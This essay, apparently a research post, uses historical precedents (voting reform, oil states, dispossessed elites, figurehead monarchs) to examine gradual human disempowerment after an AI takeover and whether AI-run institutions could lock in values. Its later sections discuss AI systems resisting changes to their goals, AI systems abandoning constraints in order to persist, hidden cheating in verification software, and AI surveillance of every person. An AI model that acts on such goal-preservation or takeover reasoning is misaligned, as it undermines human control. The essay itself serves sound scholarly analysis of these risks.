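The models of competing machines leave out courts, elections and revolts. People who lost power in the past have often used these, along with family ties and old titles, to keep some of what they had. How well that worked is indirect evidence about what could protect people after an AI takeover.

These cases can test the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and religions and fashions need people to spread them. If machines take over these roles, they argue, that need disappears and human influence fades, even if no machine tries to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment. Each loss also makes the next one harder to prevent. Voters might ask their government to protect human jobs, for instance,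 but firms that had grown rich on AI could lobby against this and pay for media that made the change look natural.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy is a historical aberration, which arose because states competing with one another needed educated, free citizens. The *intelligence curse* essays argue similarly that once capital and control of AI matter far more than people do, powerful actors gain by breaking the social contract. The change may begin before machines can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which measures disempowerment among today's AI users, predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI.

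Both kinds of disempowerment have precedents. A landowner whose rents doubled while factory owners' profits rose tenfold was relatively disempowered, and a peasant who lost his fields and could not find work was absolutely disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, so it matters whether a group that lost power could regain it.

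Retired people are only an apparent counterexample to the claim. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them. But the retired can vote, their children work, and most workers expect to be old one day. That last reason would not apply to machines, which will not become human.

### Machines that act for people

People whose work is no longer useful might still own useful machines. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that aligned AI could manage this property for them, and Trammell and Patel assume the same. Even if AI systems earned wages, copying the systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and a government could tax away more than half of the rest. Whether people could keep their property is a separate dispute.

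Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence to a small group of owners and officials, but he doubts that the small group would lose it too. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and if alignment works, they will have truthful AI advisers who can warn them about where competition is leading. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of fast systems would be working on alignment, and they would be either aligned enough to improve one another or misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

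In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes giving every person a loyal AI representative. It would invest their savings as skillfully as anyone else's and warn them if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. He thinks this would mostly solve the problem if people got these representatives early enough.

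Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that companies and states would have AI representatives too. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but can sometimes outwit them because they are human. In future the company could run a far more powerful model than its opponent could afford. Its systems would also share information and pursue a single goal, while individuals' representatives would have to reconcile millions of different goals. Kulveit still thinks representatives would help, but would add something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

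A commenter on Greenblatt's post asks what a representative could do for a worker who is worse than robots at everything and has nothing to bargain with. This seems to me the hardest question for Greenblatt, because a representative can only make good use of leverage the person already has. Past transfers of power are useful here because historians can often tell what leverage a group had.

### Why elites shared the vote

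In nineteenth-century Europe, rich men who controlled governments gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explain this as a commitment problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* An elite that fears a revolution can promise to share its income, but once the danger passes it has no reason to keep paying. The poor know this, so they are calmed not by the promise but by the vote, which lets them set taxes themselves later.

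Their model has a rich minority in power and a poor majority who can revolt only in some years. In those years, the rich either extend the vote to the poor or choose a tax to pay them off, and the poor then decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy.

Suppose 90 poor people each earn 5 units a year and 10 rich people each earn 55. These numbers are not from the paper. The highest workable tax is 40%, because above that people would move production into the home, where nobody can tax it. A revolution destroys 41.5% of the capital.

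| Situation | Income of a poor person | Income of a rich person |
|---|---|---|
| elite rule, no transfers | 5 | 55 |
| elite rule, highest transfers | 7 | 37 |
| democracy | 7 | 37 |
| after a revolution | 6.5 | 0 |

The poor would take lasting transfers over a revolution, since 7 is more than 6.5. But if they can revolt only one year in ten, the elite will pay in that year and then stop. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, such a promise is worth about 5.3 a year to the poor, so they revolt unless they get the vote. If they can revolt nine years in ten, the promise is worth about 6.8. They accept it, and the elite stays in power. (Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to the paper in 2018. Both results in this example hold even if the poor expect to win the vote the next time they can revolt.)

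So a group gets political rights if its leverage is occasional, but only money if its leverage is constant. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state long before it became a democracy in 1919. South Korea and Taiwan also responded to the threat of communism by redistributing farmland, half of it in South Korea and about a quarter in Taiwan, and neither democratised until much later.

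Britain fits the other half of the result. Parliament passed the Reform Act of 1832 after two decades of riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told it, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The act raised the electorate to 813,000 in a country of about 24 million. Lord John Russell proposed further reform several times in the 1850s, when the country was calm, but the House of Commons saw no need for it. After a downturn and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, Parliament nearly doubled the electorate, from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Redistribution followed, with taxes rising from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for income falling from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

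Examples from a few countries cannot establish that riots caused reform, since industrialisation might have caused both. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen therefore studied European countries between 1820 and 1938, measuring the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in other countries. A revolution in Paris could frighten ministers elsewhere, but their reform plans could hardly have caused it. Aidt and Jensen found that such events made extensions of the vote more likely. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Raphaël Franck found a similar effect within England, where places close to the Swing riots of 1830 were more likely to elect supporters of reform the next year.

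Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three causes besides fear: changed values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class. They accept that these probably contributed, above all to votes for women. Women's suffrage is an encouraging case because few men in power expected women to overthrow the state. It suggests that rulers sometimes share power with people they don't fear, although in this case those people included their own wives, mothers and sisters.

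### What the vote would be worth against machines

In the years before a takeover, most people are in the position of the poor in this model, and the companies and governments that control AI are the elite. People still have leverage because the economy needs their work and the state needs soldiers and police, but they may soon lose it. The model therefore implies that they shouldn't believe a promise to share the profits of AI later. They would do better to demand lasting control over AI while they still have leverage.

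In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote gives lasting control only because the model assumes that nobody can take it back once the elite has granted it. They defend this assumption by saying that people who have organised into parties are hard to exclude, but their own account of France includes a counterexample. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the year after. Political rights last as long as they are hard to remove, and machines that could replace striking workers and disloyal soldiers would make removing them easier.

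Automation can weaken or strengthen the threat of revolution. In the example, a revolt that destroyed more than 55% of the capital would leave the poor with less than the 5 units they already earn, so they would not threaten one, and the elite would give them nothing. Machines that could defend or disable themselves might push the damage past that point. But if wages fell to zero, the poor would gain from any revolt that left them something, and the elite would be safe only if revolts could not succeed. That seems likely after a takeover, since people who could not overrule the machines could not defeat them either.

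The elite can also stand for humanity, which holds power now and may hand it over. The rich in the example keep 37 of their 55 units under democracy, because a higher tax would push production out of the tax collector's reach and leave the poor worse off. They are protected because they still produce something and can withhold it. After full automation, people would lack this protection, because an AI government could take their machines without losing any output.

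### States that live on oil

Governments that earn most of their income from oil are the closest precedent for governments that no longer need their citizens' work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use them as a warning about AI, arguing that such states lose the incentive to look after their people. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose citizens receive subsidised services and often well-paid government jobs. The comparison is more convincing as a warning about citizens' political influence than about their living standards.

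In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and the special features of the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously, which weakens the demand for representation. They can also afford larger security forces. And because oil wealth does not require an educated, specialised workforce, it brings fewer of the social changes that tend to produce democracy. All three explanations would apply to a government that relied on taxes from AI companies.

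Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They objected that Ross and others mostly compared countries with one another. Oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate oil, and a weak or autocratic state may depend on oil because it never developed other industries. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, some as far back as 1800, and tested whether it became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests greater reliance on resources was associated with more democracy.

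*The Big Oil Change* (Jørgen Andersen and Ross, 2014) offers a way to reconcile the two results. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or demanded a larger share, and after that, oil did make transitions to democracy less likely. Haber and Menaldo's long series averages over both periods. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the money goes directly to the rulers. The corresponding question for AI would be whether its profits go to a government, a few companies or a broad public.

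Timing also matters. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Its voters already controlled the state when it stopped needing their taxes. This is a good argument for settling early who controls the income from AI, though Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to run its ministries, oil rigs and army.

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have little say over their governments but have kept high incomes, partly because their rulers still fear them. In early 2011, when uprisings were spreading through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on wages, housing and benefits. This looks like the payments in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and rulers with nothing to fear from a crowd would not have the same reason to pay. Gulf rulers also share a religion, a language and often family ties with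 their citizens. The foreign workers who make up most of the labour force in several of these states have none of those ties, and they receive far less.

### Families that lost their property

Some groups have lost nearly everything and recovered. China's Communist government took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, killed many of them, and later barred their children from much of the education system. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) combines local records of the land reform with modern censuses and household surveys to compare the descendants of the old elite with everyone else.

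The revolution worked at first, in that the generation that grew up under it had no economic advantage from elite parents. But the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16% more than other people and have over 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues attribute this to knowledge and values that parents passed on at home and to kinship networks that survived, neither of which the state could easily confiscate.

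The values these families passed on, diligence and schooling, became useful again only because the government changed its policies. China restored its university entrance examination in 1977 and began to open its markets the year after, so hard work and education could once more help people get ahead. If the state had never again sought educated people, the same families might have passed on the same values without benefiting from them.

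Before the Civil War, many white families in the American South held much of their wealth in enslaved people, and emancipation wiped out that wealth. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) traced white Southern families through the census from 1860 to 1940, comparing those that had been equally rich in 1860 but had owned different numbers of slaves. By 1870 the larger slaveholders were considerably poorer than the others. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

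The comparison is between families that had been equally rich, so it shows only that the larger slaveholders made up their extra loss, not that Southern planters regained their old position. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson think marriage and connections to other elite families helped, and they find less sign that skills did. The former slaveholders had also kept their lives and mostly their land, and by the end of the 1870s white Southerners again controlled the state governments.

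The same history doesn't fit well with the idea that influence follows usefulness. Southern planters depended on the people they enslaved, who had no influence. After emancipation, planters still depended on Black workers, yet Southern states took away their vote. Being needed gave enslaved people some protection against being killed, because an owner lost money if a slave died. But it gave workers power, before or after emancipation, only when they could refuse to work or take up arms. This doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who say only that the need for people is part of what keeps institutions aligned with them. It does mean that losing economic usefulness takes away leverage that many people were never able to use.

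Neither route back would work well after full automation. Skills bring a family back only if somebody will pay for them, and by then machines would do everything better. The skills themselves might also disappear. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that people will lose abilities they now take for granted as they stop relying on human decisions, creativity and care. A family that taught accountancy for two generations without practising it would have little to pass on to a third.

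Networks helped because members of the old elite could marry or go into business with people who still had money. Networks might still help some people get a larger share of whatever humans had left, but nobody will have family ties to the AIs. Recovery was also slow. Southern families took about 30 years to make up most of the loss, and an economy growing at 30% a year becomes 2,600 times larger in that time. A family that had only regained its old wealth by then would own a negligible share of the total.

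### Rulers who let others govern

Monarchs who handed government to their ministers are perhaps the closest human parallel to people who hand decision-making to AI. These monarchs often began by delegating to someone more capable and later found they could not take the authority back.

Japan's emperors reigned without governing for most of the time between 1192, when Minamoto no Yoritomo became shogun, and 1868. The shogun was in theory the emperor's general, but in practice he or his regents ran the country. It was very risky for an emperor to try to take power back. Go-Toba raised an army against the shogunate in 1221, lost, and spent the rest of his life in exile. Go-Daigo succeeded in 1333 with the help of generals who had turned against the shogunate, but one of them drove him out within three years.

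The emperors kept the throne because they were useful to the shoguns. A warlord who claimed power on his own authority encouraged every other warlord to do the same, but one appointed by the emperor could call his rivals rebels. Supporting the emperor also cost little. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the imperial household eventually had estates assessed at about 30,000 koku of rice (one koku fed a person for a year), about 0.1% of the national total. In return, the shogunate's rules of 1615 required the emperor to devote himself to learning.

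The title gave less protection when the shogunate was weak. Emperor Go-Kashiwabara came to the throne in 1500, during a century of civil war, and waited 21 years for his enthronement ceremony because the court could not pay for it. The emperors also depended on others to return to power in 1868. Samurai from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū overthrew the last shogun in the emperor's name and then largely governed the country themselves.

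The Merovingian kings of the Franks were in a similar position before they lost their throne. By the late seventh century, the mayor of the palace, who headed the royal household, commanded the army and distributed land. One mayor, Charles Martel, ruled without a king from 737 until his death in 741. His sons thought it prudent to install a new king, Childeric III. In 751 one of them, Pippin, obtained the pope's approval to become king himself. He sent Childeric to a monastery and had his long hair, the mark of the dynasty, cut off.

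Childeric kept his life but lost everything else, including any way to regain the throne. The king already had almost no power in 741. The main change by 751 was that the Church could make a new king, so Pippin no longer needed the existing one for legitimacy. Japanese shoguns either never found a comparable substitute for the emperor or never thought it worth the trouble.

Human authority could survive an AI takeover in the same way. AI systems might keep using human law, with its property registers and courts, to settle disputes among themselves because they all already recognised it. Humans would then keep their titles to land and shares, and perhaps their parliaments, for as long as keeping the system was easier than agreeing on another. Providing for humans would also become cheaper relative to output. If the economy grew at 30% a year, everything people consume today would cost about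 a tenth of a percent of output after 26 years, roughly the share the Tokugawa spent on keeping the emperor.

AI systems could replace the existing rules much more easily than an eighth-century mayor of the palace could, because they could write new ones, verify one another's consent and all switch on the same day. People would be safer if the systems valued human authority for its own sake, but then their protection would come from the systems' goals, and their formal title to authority would add little.

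British monarchs are a middle case. Tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, though he has no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Parliament won much of that control by force, in the civil war that led to Charles I's execution in 1649 and in the overthrow of James II in 1688. Later monarchs gave up most of the rest under pressure but without a war, and kept their palaces and a large income. Because the transfer began violently, the monarchy is only partial evidence that power can be lost gradually.

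### The groups that left no descendants

These cases overrepresent groups that survived. Alesina and colleagues could survey only the grandchildren of people who lived long enough to have children. Suppose a quarter of the elite families had died out and the rest now earn 16% more than average. If the missing families are counted as earning nothing, the old elite as a whole earns 13% less than average. The recovery of the surviving families therefore doesn't establish that the whole group recovered.

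Looking at displaced elites also gives an optimistic picture of what happens to people who lose power. These elites usually spoke the victors' language, knew how to govern and had relatives among them. Peoples often fared far worse when newcomers wanted their land more than their labour. Between 1846 and 1870, disease, hunger and killing reduced the Native population of California from about 150,000 to about 30,000. The settlers did not need Native people's consent to run the state, and the land was worth more to them empty. This case is closer than that of the Japanese court to Korinek's model, in which machines outbid people for land.

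No historical case fully tests the claim of Kulveit and colleagues, because every ruler in these cases needed many people. The shogun needed farmers, Pippin needed soldiers and bishops, and an oil state needs officials and guards even if it imports its engineers. People in any of these groups could hesitate, defect or demand something in return. A fully automated state would have no such people, so past cases cannot directly show how it would treat people outside it.

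Both sides were also human in every case. Victors needed the same air, water and food as the people they displaced, so they could not poison the country without harming themselves. They grew old and died, which gave the losers another chance with each new generation. Some married into the families they had defeated. AI systems would have none of these limits unless somebody built them in.

Other differences favour people. Most of the victors took land or wealth because there was not enough for everyone, and many had grievances against those they replaced. Machines in a rapidly growing economy would give up little by being generous, and they might have no grievances. Humanity also has a chance to shape the goals of its successors before they take power, which neither the Merovingians nor the Chinese landlords had. How much this helps depends on whether those goals would last.

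## Whether the values in charge would be locked in

Human governments have rarely kept the same goals for long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and regimes that survived for centuries changed their goals as rulers died and ideas spread. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could end this pattern by making it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

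They argue that machines can store values without loss, that AI-run institutions can carry out those values faithfully, and that an institution that starts with enough power can prevent anything from disrupting it. They mostly discuss whether lock-in is possible and say little about how likely it is. They also leave aside whether a stable institution could exist after a takeover by misaligned AI. Much of their reasoning would also apply in that case, since an AI that had seized power could store its goals, check its successors and suppress rivals by the same methods. But it would have its own alignment problem each time it built an AI smarter than itself.

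### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world. Before the event, there is real uncertainty about how that feature will turn out. Human extinction is one example. In "global value lock-in", powerful actors could have ended up with many different values, but now hold only a few and are very unlikely to adopt others.

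The philosopher Toby Ord uses a stricter definition, under which key aspects of the future are locked in when they are almost impossible to change. After a takeover, values could be locked in under the looser definition but not under Ord's, because machines might be able to change their goals but never want to. William MacAskill, also a philosopher, treats cases like this as central in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that the looser definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision that nobody can undo from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and would still listen to a new argument.

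An institution can also be stable against some things and not others. A constitution might resist coups, invasions and legal maneuvering but be changed by a popular vote.

Values can become locked in without anyone intending it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models people whose AI systems adapt to them while they jointly shape society's norms. A whole population may find it harder to escape fixed values than a single person does. The danger is greater in networks where a few people have a great many connections, because values that become fixed in those people spread to everyone else. AI systems that faithfully learned human values could therefore learn some that had become fixed by accident.

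### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves only part of what people think. People today can read the Bible but cannot ask those who wrote it about genetic engineering. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that future institutions could store whole minds instead, either as computer emulations of human brains or as AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institutions' founders. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever judges disagreed about the US Constitution.

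Keeping such a file intact is mostly a matter of making copies and repairing them. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, and each has an independent 1% chance of going bad in any period. At the end of the period the copies vote, and the majority version replaces the others. The file is lost only if at least three copies go bad in the same period, which has a probability of

$$10(0.01)^3(0.99)^2 + 5(0.01)^4(0.99) + (0.01)^5 \approx 0.00001.$$

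The first term covers the ten ways exactly three copies can fail. The institution would lose its values about once in 100,000 periods, and each additional pair of copies makes such a loss much rarer.

| Copies | Chance of losing the file in one period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion |

The repairs matter as much as the copies. If a period is a year and the institution never holds the vote, there is an even chance that most of the five copies will be bad after 69 years. If it votes every month, with the same yearly chance of damage to each copy, it would lose the file about once in 14 million years.

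Machines could also make mistakes when reasoning with the values they store. A similar remedy is to have several computers perform each step and use the most common answer in the next one. The duplication needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation a thousand times longer needs far less than a thousand times as much duplication.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. If there is also a 0.1% chance per period of a fault that ruins every copy at once, the institution loses its values about once in 1,000 periods, however many copies it has. Storing the copies on different continents, and later on different planets, protects them from earthquakes and meteors, but not from a flaw in the software they all run or a forged update they all accept.

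A vote among copies also does not settle what the stored values mean. Five perfect copies of the instruction "protect human beings" do not determine whether an emulated brain is a human being. The systems using those copies might all agree on an answer that the people who wrote the instruction would have rejected. Error correction also preserves any mistakes the founders made.

### Carrying the values out

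An institution that wanted to keep its values would need AI systems that shared them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this version of the alignment problem is easier than the usual one, partly because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. Founders who worried about what their great-grandchildren would believe might accept an AI that shared most of their values, because those values would be passed on imperfectly only once instead of every generation. They expect the problem to be solvable with enough time and money, but think the world may deploy AGI before anyone has solved it.

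The harder part is keeping the systems aligned while they learn. People seem to store their values in intertwined habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, rather than in a separate list that could be protected from change. If AI systems are similar, learning a new fact or skill might sometimes shift what they want, even if every computer worked perfectly. The concepts used to state a goal might also change. For example, an AI told to protect nations would need to decide what to do once nations no longer existed.

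The proposed answer is to give the most power to the systems that have changed least. In a difficult case, the institution would start fresh copies of the original AI, give each the facts in a different order and let them argue. If their verdicts depended on the order, something other than the original values would be deciding the case. The institution could also ask a less experienced copy whether an experienced system's conclusions broke a rule it never wanted broken. The institution would frequently reset systems doing routine work to a tested state. Systems doing research would need more time to think, so copies that had thought less about the subject would have to approve every new design.

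But if a fresh copy rejects an experienced copy's conclusion, the experienced copy may have been corrupted or may have learned something. A judge from 1800 would have found many modern rulings shocking, but most people today would not take that as proof that the law had gone wrong. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that the difference between drift and learning depends on the goal. An institution that feared drift above all could avoid having to tell them apart by forbidding its systems to investigate troublesome ideas, or by stopping technological progress. Incoherent values could then survive because nobody was allowed to examine them. Such an institution might be very stable but look after people badly, since it would be slow to recognise the kind of delayed danger that worries Growiec and Prettner.

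### Why past regimes fell

No institution has been permanent so far, which is evidence that none will be. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the usual causes of change need not continue.

A world government would have no outsiders to threaten it. Foreigners have destroyed many regimes, as when Spanish conquerors and their local allies ended the Aztec empire about a century after it began. Outsiders can also unsettle a country just by existing, as when Soviet officials lost faith in communism after seeing richer and happier societies elsewhere.

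Rulers also age and die, and their successors want different things. AI systems do not age, and copies would protect them from assassination. But it is unclear how much rulers' ageing mattered in the past. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years.

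New technology changes values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would stop once there was nothing important left to invent. They might stop sooner, because a ruler with an overwhelming lead could adopt each new technology before anyone else could use it to catch up.

The last cause is rebellion, and a fully automated state would have no human soldiers or officials to join one. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but could be much surer of AI supporters.

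Removing most of these causes would not be enough. Suppose four causes each have a 2% chance per year of ending a regime. The regime would last 12.5 years on average. Removing one cause would raise the average to about 17 years, and removing three would raise it to 50. Any cause that remains limits how long the regime can be expected to last, so lasting millions of years would require reducing the risk from every cause to almost zero at the same time.

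Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution could lock in its values, if necessary by assigning an AI to watch each person. They estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. That is $88,000 a year for every person watched, several times the world's average income, but the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. They doubt the institution would need so much surveillance, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, amassing a rival army or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It could let people say whatever they liked, because its supporters would not be looking for reasons to defect. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world.

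This is mildly reassuring about human survival, because machines that wanted to stay in power forever would not have to kill anyone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe killing as far beyond what stability requires. But stability would not require keeping people alive either, so their survival would depend on whether the machines had some other reason to keep them alive.

### Millions of years or trillions

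Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid. They are less certain of the remaining step, that AI systems would carry out the values faithfully, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could last that long without changing at all. Even this depends on machines being hardier than people. Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster wipes out humanity or permanently destroys civilisation at about one in 10,000 per century, which would leave only a 37% chance of surviving a million years. Asteroids and volcanoes are dangerous mainly because they fill the air with dust, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. Machines with nuclear power or stored fuel could wait for the dust to settle, but people would survive only if the machines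 also stored food for them.

After one or two billion years the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, so an institution that lasted longer would have to settle other star systems and keep its distant branches loyal. It might also meet aliens at least as powerful as itself, though probably not for billions of years. Leaving aliens aside, the three think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they give this at least a 20% chance of being feasible. That is an estimate of whether such a society is possible, and the chance that anyone builds one is lower.

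### Events that could fix the future

MacAskill goes further and argues that events with permanent effects are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. The events he has in mind are

- AI-enforced institutions, such as a constitution or a treaty that no later government can break;
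- a concentration of power in one country, company or person;
- the settlement of space, if whoever first occupies a star system can defend it indefinitely;
- the first immortal beings, either digital or biological;
- the design of new beings, whose makers choose what they will want;
- self-modification, as when a zealot makes his own faith unshakeable.

He adds that technological maturity, the point at which there is nothing major left to invent, would remove a further source of upheaval.

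Some of these could work together. A dictator might not need secret police if he could design citizens who sincerely approved of him. Lock-in could also happen without a single ruler. If defence became much easier than attack, many independent powers could each keep what they had, and the original division of resources might last for ever. This is one of the more hopeful possibilities for people, because a human community with secure defences could survive alongside machines it could not overrule, provided it had acquired its territory before the division became permanent.

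MacAskill also thinks small advantages could grow into permanent ones. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such stages would cover more than a million years. If each had a 95% chance of success, the government would have a 42% chance of getting through all of them. At 99% per stage, it would have an 84% chance. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing its risk of failure from one stage to the next.

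Overall, MacAskill expects this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. A one-in-three chance that everything is settled this century, and a two-in-three chance that nothing is, would give that figure, but so would many smaller events that each settled a little. The figure is therefore not a one-in-three forecast of lock-in, and still less of lock-in under AI rule. MacAskill supports it with a list of mechanisms and a judgement that people who can entrench their power usually try to. Both are plausible, but neither explains why the figure should be a third rather than a tenth or a half.

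### One dominant AI

Growiec and Prettner make a stronger claim than Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They argue that an AI's values stay fixed by default, even if no one builds an institution to preserve them, because an AI that comes to want something else will achieve less of what it wants now. For example, an AI that wants to make paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if it came to want staples instead, so it resists the change.

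This is a good argument that the AI would want to preserve its goals, but it does not show that the AI would succeed. Growiec and Prettner themselves point out that an AI that improves itself or builds a successor may reinterpret its goals along the way, and some of the goals' implications may change. The AI would resist a change it recognised, but a slight shift in what it understood by "paperclip" could look like better understanding to both the AI and its successor.

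If each redesign carried a 1% chance of altering the AI's goals in some important way, the goals would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 redesigns, and software might go through that many quickly. Checks by earlier versions would lower the risk, but those versions would be judging something more intelligent than themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making each new system only slightly more capable and having several testers examine it. An AI could avoid the risk by never improving itself, but that would be safe only if no rival kept improving.

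### Many rivals

The models of machine competition suggest the opposite, that the goals in charge will change. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines that secretly devote slightly more output to copying themselves displace those that serve people. *Artificial Id* (2026) lists a related risk, that AI systems which adapt in order to keep running may abandon aligned behaviour if breaking a constraint helps them persist. In these cases the goals in charge can change without any system deciding to change its own, because systems with less competitive goals become rarer.

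Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they outnumbered the hunter-gatherers when the two groups fought. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer or a farmer's subject, although most people would probably not have chosen this.

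Assadi thinks only a world government, very strong coordination between rivals, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent an evolutionary future. If there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 50% chance that coordination then fails, and a 50% chance that defenders then lack a strong advantage, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 15%.

Coordination might be easier for machines than for people. Two rivals could jointly build an AI to enforce a treaty, and MacAskill thinks better tools for reading an AI's goals would let each side verify it. Assadi is less sure, and cites a 2015 contest to write a nuclear warhead inspection program that looked honest but secretly cheated. The winner's program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Rivals who build an AI together would have to worry about the same trick in a far larger program.

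Competition also need not favour selfish goals. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a hopeful argument that an AI that cares about people can gather power exactly as a ruthless one does, and differ only in how it eventually uses it. In the earlier example, generous systems that started with 99% of machine wealth lost their lead because their spending on people grew with that wealth. If they instead gave people a fixed amount each year, equal to 5% of their starting wealth, then with returns of 30% they would end up with about five sixths of the wealth they would have had if they had given nothing, and would still own almost 99% of the total. Competition therefore makes it much harder to give people a constant share of a growing economy than to give them a fixed income.

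Carlsmith doubts that the argument always works, because good agents may refuse to lie or to exploit others, and they have fragile humans to protect. The hardest rivals would be systems he calls "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would consider a waste. Nobody could negotiate with a locust to slow down, because it has no other use for the resources it would save. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require someone to keep such systems from gaining power, although he finds that much control frightening too. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk is less worried and guesses that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value, but would also want protection if attack proved easier than defence in space.

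The lock-in argument and the selection models therefore disagree mostly about how many powers there are. A single dominant AI can take its time, test its successors and destroy any copy that behaves oddly. Error correction also leaves very little variation for natural selection to act on. Competition forces rivals to be less cautious, and none of them can correct the others' copies. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI to dominate eventually. In that case, selection might first shape its goals and lock-in might then preserve them. A dominant AI could also lose control of its own parts if they differed enough to compete with one another.

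### When good values last

A good future has to last, which may require some of the lock-in that people often discuss as a danger. For humanity to have a 90% chance of surviving another million years, the extinction hazard would have to stay below about one in ten million a year. An arrangement whose goals changed every few generations seems unlikely to achieve that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that some stability may be needed just to stop bad values from becoming permanent later. They also give basic human rights as an example of something people might want to secure permanently.

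Machines that kept such commitments could protect people better than any human government has. The reasons for the commitments would not be forgotten, and nobody would have to persuade each new generation of officials to honor them. Very rich people might also be able to have stability without giving up much comfort.

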